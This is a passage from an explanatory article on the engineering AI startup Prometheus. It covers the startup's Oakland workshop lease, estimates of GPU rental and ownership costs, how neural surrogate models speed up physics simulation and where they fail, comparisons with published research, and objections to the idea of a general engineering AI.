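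According to 宇航猿, Prometheus chose the site for its high-amperage industrial power. Lansing (2026), in *Move Fast And Break Things, Quietly*, uses property records to describe both leases as manufacturing leases and writes that neither company is building a data center there. Oakland also has a year-long moratorium on new data centers.

The power supply may still have been a reason. Furnaces, machine tools and large 3D printers all need heavy current, and a company that designs physical products has to build and test some of them. But an ordinary industrial connection would be much too small for a large GPU cluster. A supply of 4,000 amps at 480 volts, which is generous for a single building, delivers about 3.3 megawatts (√3 × 480 × 4,000). That is enough for about 2,200 GPUs at the 1,500 watts per GPU that Colossus needed. The building's actual supply is not public, but running even 10,000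 GPUs would take several times that much power, so Kosic's main cluster is almost certainly somewhere else.

Neither Prometheus nor Tesla announced its lease, and some residents resent that. Lansing argues that AI companies have learned how unpopular data centers are and now move into neighborhoods quietly, with the same effect on inequality. On 5 December residents marched on the building and demanded that both companies leave, according to *West Oakland Residents Demand Tesla, Bezos-Backed AI Startup Exit American Steel Building* (2026), published by Focal News, a small local outlet. They also want Oakland to impose a moratorium on "physical AI" projects. A workshop uses less electricity and water than a data center, so the case against it rests more on rents, jobs and who benefits.

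### What 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs would cost

A year has 8,760 hours, so renting 10,000 GPUs for a year costs $87.6 million for every dollar of the hourly price per GPU, and renting 100,000 costs $876 million. The right price is hard to find because large customers negotiate theirs in private.

The $2 an hour assumed earlier for older GPUs is a reasonable lower figure. The upper figure, $7.80, comes from Anthropic's contract with SpaceX and overstates the true price. The middle row is a guess at what a large customer might pay for newer chips during a shortage.

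| Price per GPU per hour | 10,000 GPUs for a year | 100,000 GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $175 million | $1.75 billion |
| $4.00 | $350 million | $3.5 billion |
| $7.80 | $683 million | $6.8 billion |

Prometheus could afford 10,000 GPUs at any of these prices for many years, but 100,000 GPUs at $4 an hour each would cost $10.5 billion over three years, or 72% of everything it has raised.

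We can also use the funding to roughly estimate how many GPUs Prometheus can rent. If "most" of the $12 billion means at least $6 billion, and Prometheus spends it on rent over three years, it gets about 114,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, 57,000 at $4 or 29,000 at $7.80. The estimate relies on a secondhand report, but it suggests that Kosic has tens of thousands of GPUs to plan for, compared with 100,000 in the original Colossus. Prometheus's GPUs are also divided between its own cluster and its suppliers' clusters, so a single training run probably can't use all of them.

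Owning GPUs is cheaper than renting them for a company that can keep them busy. At the $35,000 per chip that Pilz and colleagues estimated for Colossus's hardware, 10,000 GPUs would cost $350 million, about the same as renting them for a year at $4 an hour each. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds only about $1,050 per GPU per year. The purchase therefore pays for itself in roughly one year compared with renting at $4, and in a little over two compared with renting at $2. These estimates exclude the building, repairs, staff and interest, which would all lengthen the payback period.

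Buying GPUs is also harder to undo than renting them. Prometheus hasn't released a product and may not yet know how much computing its customers will need, and GPUs lose value quickly as faster ones appear. The sensible arrangement is to own enough for the work that runs constantly and rent the rest, which is roughly what Bezos and Bajaj described in June. Kosic then has to estimate how much work that is. GPUs that cost $35,000 each will sit idle if he overestimates, and Prometheus will have to rent more during a shortage, at whatever price suppliers ask, if he underestimates.

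## The engineering AI that Prometheus is building

Prometheus needs so much computing power because it wants to replace years of building and testing prototypes with calculation. Bezos told Axios that getting 10% more thrust from an existing jet engine can take a manufacturer ten years. He hopes to make the whole cycle, from idea to mass production, at least ten times faster. In May 2026 he called the product "a very, very modern version" of computer-aided design (CAD), the software engineers use to draw parts (GeekWire, 2026). A month later he said in an interview that going faster means simulating all the physics, and even the manufacturing processes, inside a computer (transcript in CNBC, 2026).

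### How engineers test a design by simulation

Numerical simulation computes how a design behaves by approximately solving the equations of physics. For fluid moving through a valve in a fuel line, these are partial differential equations, which relate the pressure and speed at each point to how they change nearby and over time. Nobody can solve them exactly for a shape as complicated as a real valve, so the engineer divides the space inside it into millions of small cells. A program called a solver calculates how much fluid passes between neighboring cells during a tiny step of time, updates every cell, and repeats this thousands of times.

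Accurate simulations take a lot of computation. If the cells are too large, the simulation misses small eddies that may make the valve vibrate. Halving the width of the cells in all three directions multiplies their number by eight. Many solvers must then also halve the time step, because the calculation becomes unstable if fluid can cross more than one cell per step. The total work rises 16-fold, and halving the width again raises it to 256 times the original.

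The engineer also has to clean up the drawing, choose the cells and set the pressures and temperatures at the edges. Setting up a single simulation often takes days or weeks, according to 宇航猿. Each simulation covers only one design, so if the valve vibrates, the engineer changes its shape and starts again.

### Surrogate models, with an example

A surrogate model is a neural network that predicts a simulation's result directly from the design. Engineers train it on designs they have already simulated, adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the simulated results. A prediction then takes seconds, because the network does a single pass of multiplications instead of calculating thousands of small time steps.

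Suppose a company wants the best of 10,000 valve designs, and one simulation occupies a machine for 8 hours.

| Step | Simulating everything | Using a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating 1,000 designs to train on | | 8,000 hours |
| Evaluating all 10,000 designs | 80,000 hours | About 8 hours, at 3 seconds each |
| Simulating the best 20 again | | 160 hours |
| Total | 80,000 hours | About 8,200 hours, plus training |

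On 100 machines, the wait falls from 33 days to about three and a half, plus perhaps a day to train the network.

Almost all of the remaining time goes to the 1,000 training simulations, so a surrogate is a poor choice for a small job. An engineer who wants to compare 200 designs can simulate them all in 1,600 hours. But a second search among similar valves needs no new training data and takes only about 170 hours. This reuse is the commercial case for a company like Prometheus, which could pay for the training once and sell access to the model to many engineers.

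### Designs unlike the training data

A surrogate can be badly wrong about designs that differ from those in its training data. For a simple wing section, the lift coefficient (a standard measure of lift) rises by about 0.11 for each degree that the wing tilts into the wind. A surrogate trained on angles up to 10 degrees will probably extend this trend and predict about 2.0 at 18 degrees. But the air breaks away from the wing at around 15 degrees, so the true figure at 18 may be half the prediction.

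Screening makes this worse because it selects for the surrogate's mistakes. If the surrogate greatly overrates 100 of the 10,000 valves, the "best" 20 will probably all come from that 100. Simulating them again exposes the error, but by then the company has used its 8,200 hours and still has no good valve. It will also never find the good designs that the surrogate underrated, since nobody simulates those.

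Engineers usually address this by adding the 20 new results to the training data, retraining the surrogate and screening again. Ten rounds would bring the total to roughly 9,700 hours plus training, still about an eighth of the hours needed to simulate every design. Engineers can also train several surrogates separately and simulate the designs for which their predictions differ most.

Average accuracy gives little warning of the problem. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of Nvidia's forecasting network FourCastNet, one of them on data with every cyclone of category 3 or above removed. That version forecast the world's weather about as well as the version trained on all the data, but it failed on category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network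 could still forecast them there with some skill, evidently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

One reason to train an engineering model on a very wide range of products is that learning the physics of one product can help with another that shares it. But engineers most want new designs from such a tool, and these are the most likely to fall outside any training set.

### Several kinds of physics in one model

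At the Semafor conference in November 2026, Bajaj used the radio module in a phone as an example of a part that needs several branches of engineering at once. The circuit gives off heat, the heat makes the materials expand, and both effects can change the signal. In a conventional multiphysics simulation, solvers for heat, mechanics and electromagnetism may have to exchange results repeatedly until they agree. A single network trained on the combined results could predict all three together.

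The different branches also share some mathematics. For steady heat flow and for a static electric field, the equations are

∇·(k∇T) = −q and ∇·(ε∇V) = −ρ

In the first, T is temperature, k how well the material conducts heat, and q the heat produced at each point. In the second, V is voltage, ε measures how the material responds to a field, and ρ is the electric charge. Apart from the names, the equations are the same, so what a network learns from one problem may help with the other. If broad training of this kind cut the 1,000 valve simulations to 50, the search would take about 570 hours. (The 50 is a guess, and the real saving will vary a lot between products.)

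宇航猿 reports that Prometheus has built surrogates and a unified multiphysics model, but doesn't attribute this to Bezos, Bajaj or anyone else. In June, Deutscher wrote that the company hadn't disclosed its method.

Prometheus's hiring offers a clue to what it is building. WIRED's *Jeff Bezos' New AI Venture Quietly Acquired an Agentic Computing Startup* reports that Kamyar Azizzadenesheli, formerly of Nvidia, joined in 2025. He had helped develop neural operators, which are networks that take in a whole field, such as the temperature throughout an object, and produce another. One common type breaks the field into waves of different lengths, multiplies each wave by learned numbers and adds the waves up. It can therefore work on a fine grid after training on a coarse one, although it won't necessarily get the fine details right.

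Prometheus also has Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit as founding advisers. They are two of the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. The company could easily be using both approaches.

### Making the training data

Bezos and Bajaj told Hoffman in June that Prometheus simulates most of its training data but gets some from manufacturers' tests. They declined to name the manufacturers but said some of this data came from working with companies on their production processes.

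Bezos gave inconsistent answers that day about how much this data protects Prometheus from competitors. When CNBC asked whether the data gave the company a moat, he said Prometheus's work was "very differentiated" because a model like this needs data that is hard to get. But he told Hoffman that the work was so difficult that moats were the last thing he worried about.

A surrogate trained on simulated data can be fast, but it can't be more accurate than the solver that produced the data. If the solver treats a cast metal part as perfectly solid, the surrogate will never predict that tiny holes in the metal will make it crack. Simulating the best 20 designs again with the same solver repeats the mistake, so engineers can find it only by putting a real part on a test bench.

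A few hundred good measurements may help Prometheus more than another million simulations. Engineers can use them to correct the simulation software, or they can train a neural network on simulated data, which is easier to produce, and then adjust it with the measurements. Both methods work best for physics with reliable equations, such as heat flow in a solid block. They are harder to apply to welding or casting, where small differences in material and technique affect the result and factories often haven't recorded them.

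### Agents that operate the software

A fast surrogate doesn't help much if an engineer still has to spend a week preparing the problem. Prometheus wants software agents to do this work too. An agent would turn a written request into a list of requirements, draw a candidate part, choose what to simulate, read the results and change the drawing. General Agents, which Prometheus bought in 2025, had already made an agent called Ace that operates a computer, according to WIRED.

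Bajaj doesn't expect existing CAD programs to disappear. He told CNBC that for aircraft and jet engines they are the "system of record", meaning they hold the official version of the design that everybody works from. But he thinks engineers need better ways to draw parts and to check early whether a factory can make them.

This is what Bajaj meant by "an end-to-end AI problem" (GeekWire, 2026). Each step feeds the next, so an early error can spoil everything after it. If the agent misreads "100 bar" as the pressure at which the valve should burst, rather than the pressure it must survive, even a perfect surrogate will only help it optimize the design for the wrong requirement.

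### Running simulation and training side by side

Prometheus's infrastructure engineers have to run many separate simulations alongside large training runs, and the two kinds of work run best on different chips. Simulation software commonly uses 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over thousands of steps, but training works well with 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. An engineer like Kosic can buy separate machines for simulation or ask the software's programmers to use less precise numbers where that is safe.

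Simulations also produce a lot of data. Suppose each has 100 million cells, with five quantities per cell (three for velocity, plus pressure and temperature) and 4 bytes per quantity. One snapshot would take 2 gigabytes, and a simulation saved as 100 snapshots would take 200. Storing 100,000 such simulations would take 20 petabytes, and reading them all once a day during training would require about 230 gigabytes per second. The team may prefer to store fewer snapshots, or to train on each simulation as it finishes and then delete most of its data.

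The engineers then have to balance how fast the simulations produce data with how fast training uses it. If the simulations are too slow, the training GPUs sit idle or process the same data too often. If they are too fast, the company pays for data it isn't using yet. The right balance keeps changing because the engineers use each retrained model to choose the next simulations.

One advantage of running both training and simulations is that the spare servers a training run needs in case of failure can run short simulations while they wait, since little is lost if those are interrupted. Simulations that don't depend on each other also suit rented machines in scattered places. Bajaj told CNBC that Prometheus's computing suppliers include AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

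Kosic has done both kinds of work, first on the simulation service at OnScale and then at OpenAI and xAI. Prometheus hasn't said how it divides its machines between the two kinds of work.

### Twelve hours for a chip, a radio or a valve

In June, Bezos said only that some simulations ran much faster than with traditional techniques on internal benchmarks, and he gave no figures. Tiarsmith reports that at the November conference he said Prometheus's tools had designed analog chips and radios in 12 hours, work that would take 10 to 20 people months. An analog chip handles continuously varying signals, such as a voltage from a sensor, and its design still depends heavily on experience. 宇航猿 also lists valves and says the work would take people six to nine months.

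That is between 60 and 180 person-months of work, and in calendar time the system would be roughly 365 to 550 times as fast. But design is only part of developing a product. If design takes three of the ten years needed for a new jet engine and the AI makes it instantaneous, the other seven years remain, so the whole program is only 1.4 times as fast. To make the program ten times as fast, Prometheus also has to cut most of the time spent on prototypes, tests and factory preparation, and it has announced no results in those areas.

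Neither account says which parts the system designed or what specifications they met. For a chip, these would include noise, power use and operating temperature range, and for a valve, pressure, leakage and how many times it can open before it wears out. We also don't know how much computing the system used in the 12 hours, how many attempts failed, how much people helped, or whether anyone has built and tested the results.

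The human figure is also uncertain. Six to nine months could be a measured time for the same parts or someone's estimate for a typical project, and it might include meetings and tests that the 12-hour figure doesn't include. Prometheus could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving a human team and its system the same written specifications, then having an outside laboratory test what both produced.

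宇航猿 describes a test in which an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory asked the system, in a single prompt, to redesign it. The system compared a four-rotor craft, a fixed-wing aircraft and a helicopter with two rotors turning in opposite directions on one axis. It chose the last, the design NASA used for the real helicopter, Ingenuity. It also calculated dimensions such as blade width and generated a list of requirements. It reportedly asks questions when the engineer's intention is unclear.

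Blade width is a sensible thing to calculate. The Martian atmosphere is only about 1% as dense as Earth's, while gravity is 38% as strong. Lift depends on the density, the blade area and the square of the blade speed, so to lift the same craft, area times speed squared must be about 38 times as large as on Earth. Spinning the blades faster can't make up the whole difference, because their tips would approach the speed of sound.

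But Ingenuity is famous, and its design is described in papers, articles and videos. If any of these were in the training data, the system could have recalled the answer instead of deriving it. NASA also stacked the rotors partly because the helicopter had to travel folded up under a rover. Unless the prompt included that constraint, arriving at the same layout may count slightly against the system. A helicopter whose design NASA hadn't published would have been a better test.

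Blue Origin is privately trying the tools on two projects, according to 宇航猿, who doesn't name the projects or report any results. These trials could become the best evidence that the tools work, because Blue Origin builds and tests its own hardware. But Bezos owns Blue Origin, so it would be more convincing if an unrelated manufacturer paid for the tools and then bought them again.

### Published results for similar models

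Other groups have published results that make parts of the Prometheus plan look realistic. In *AB-UPT* (2025), Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues trained neural networks on simulations with more than 100 million cells to predict the airflow around cars without a new simulation. Training took less than a day on a single GPU, and the network then predicted the pressure and airflow within seconds. It could work directly from a CAD drawing, so the engineer doesn't have to divide the space around the car into cells first.

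Their most detailed dataset contains about 500 variants of one car. The cars they kept for testing came from the same family, so the result is good evidence for the valve example but little evidence about a truck or an unusual new shape. They also measured accuracy against the solver's answers, not wind tunnel measurements.

*Walrus* (McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the general model that Prometheus wants. It is a Transformer trained on 19 kinds of simulation, including exploding stars, sound waves and thick liquids. It predicted how these systems change over time better than earlier general models did. But most of these systems behave roughly like fluids, and the tests mainly compared it with other neural networks, not with the best conventional solvers. None of the tests involved designing anything.

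Weather forecasting offers the best comparison between AI and very good conventional methods. In *A foundation model for the Earth system* (2025), Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues trained a network, Aurora, on more than a million hours of data about the atmosphere and oceans. Aurora outperformed the official forecasting systems on air quality, ocean waves, tropical cyclone paths and high-resolution weather, using a tiny fraction of the computation per forecast. This is a strong result because weather agencies have improved those systems for decades. But the agencies also have decades of measurements from all over the same planet, and Prometheus has no comparable data on valves.

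Many claims of speed in this field don't hold up under a fair comparison. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews 76 articles in which a neural network supposedly beat a standard solver. In 60 of them, the solver was a weak baseline, such as a slow method or one run at much higher accuracy than the network achieved.

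Suppose a network is 1,000 times as fast as a solver with very fine cells, but only as accurate as the same solver with cells four times as wide. The coarser simulation is about 256 times as fast as the fine one, so the network's real advantage is about fourfold, before counting the time spent on simulations and training. We can't judge Bezos's remark about benchmarks because he mentioned neither the accuracy nor the solver.

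The same caution applies to Accelerated Understanding, the startup whose founders turned Prometheus down. Dastin reports in *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* that the startup's physics model, which uses neural operators, handled 5 trillion pieces of data in one prompt. The article compares this to reading *War and Peace* 5 million times in one sitting.

The number is less unusual in physics. A simulation with a billion cells, five quantities per cell and 1,000 snapshots also comes to 5 trillion. Simulations of this size are large, but supercomputers have run them for years. The company's claim would be more useful if it included an error rate and a run time to compare with a good solver's.

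### Objections to a general engineer

An anonymous early researcher at Prometheus thinks the goal itself is mistaken. This person told an outlet, which 宇航猿 doesn't name, that engineering is so broad that there is no such thing as "a general engineer". Human engineers specialize for good reasons, and learning about turbulent air doesn't teach a model how steel cracks or which welds a factory can do reliably.

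Bezos partly agrees about the breadth. He told CNBC that there are thousands of manufacturing processes, including hundreds of kinds of welding, and that the company can't concentrate on a few because even a phone requires many of them. He expects very significant progress to come piece by piece over about ten years.

Prometheus can answer that its customers need one program that produces a good valve or a good radio, not one network that does everything. The program could contain dozens of specialized models, and the company could sell it one industry at a time. It wouldn't be "general" in the literal sense, and the cost of the data would grow with each new field, but selling it might still be a very good business.

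The next worry is that an engineering AI's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's. An error in a design can ruin a whole batch of chips or burst a pipe. In late May 2026, Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded during a test on the launchpad, GeekWire reported. Two weeks later Bezos said that the company was rebuilding the site and would fly again before the end of the year. Nothing connects Prometheus's tools with the accident, but it shows how much damage a single failure can do even when engineers have tested the parts for years.

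A careful company would still simulate the final design with a trusted solver and then build and test it, so most of the AI's errors would cause delays rather than deaths. But much of the promised saving comes from building fewer prototypes, which is how engineers discover what their simulations left out. A manufacturer could start by using the AI to explore more designs while keeping all its tests, and drop a test only after the AI's predictions had been right for many products in a row.

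Regulators will limit how far this can go. The Federal Aviation Administration requires the maker of a new jet engine to show that the casing will contain a broken fan blade and that the engine can withstand bird strikes. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices and, in 2023, published guidance on how companies can show that a simulation is credible. Both agencies accept calculations for some purposes, but the company has to show that they match reality. This will be easier for a conventional solver with a long track record than for a neural network that its supplier retrains every few months.

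Bezos doesn't object to safety rules of this kind. He told CNBC he was glad bridges have to meet engineering standards, and that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying tools. Approval also comes after most of the design work, so a better tool can help a company reach the official tests sooner and pass them the first time.

The greatest commercial danger for Prometheus is probably that general-purpose AI models could do the same work by operating ordinary simulation software. When CNBC's interviewer raised this, Bezos replied that reading a thousand books on gymnastics wouldn't make him a good gymnast. In November he added that Newton, Einstein, Maxwell and a few others of their rank, locked in a room together, probably couldn't make a toaster oven. Bajaj argued that people don't build bridges or jet engines with words alone, and that models of shapes, forces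 and fields need new methods.

These replies explain why reading isn't enough, but a model with access to a solver can also run simulations. Human engineers can't work out the airflow through a valve in their heads either, so they run a program. Bezos says that language models are very good at coding and mathematics, which are most of the skills needed to prepare a simulation, run it and interpret the result. A general-purpose agent could carry out the whole valve example, including running the 1,000 simulations and training the surrogate.

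If most of an engineer's delay comes from setting up simulations, the big AI companies could remove it without knowing much about valves, and Prometheus would have little to protect it. If the delay comes from the computing itself, a company that has already paid for the simulations has an advantage, because its customers can skip those 8,000 hours. Real test results from manufacturers would be even harder to copy. Prometheus's heavy spending on data and computing fits the view that computing causes the delay, but its purchase of General Agents suggests it also takes the setup explanation seriously.
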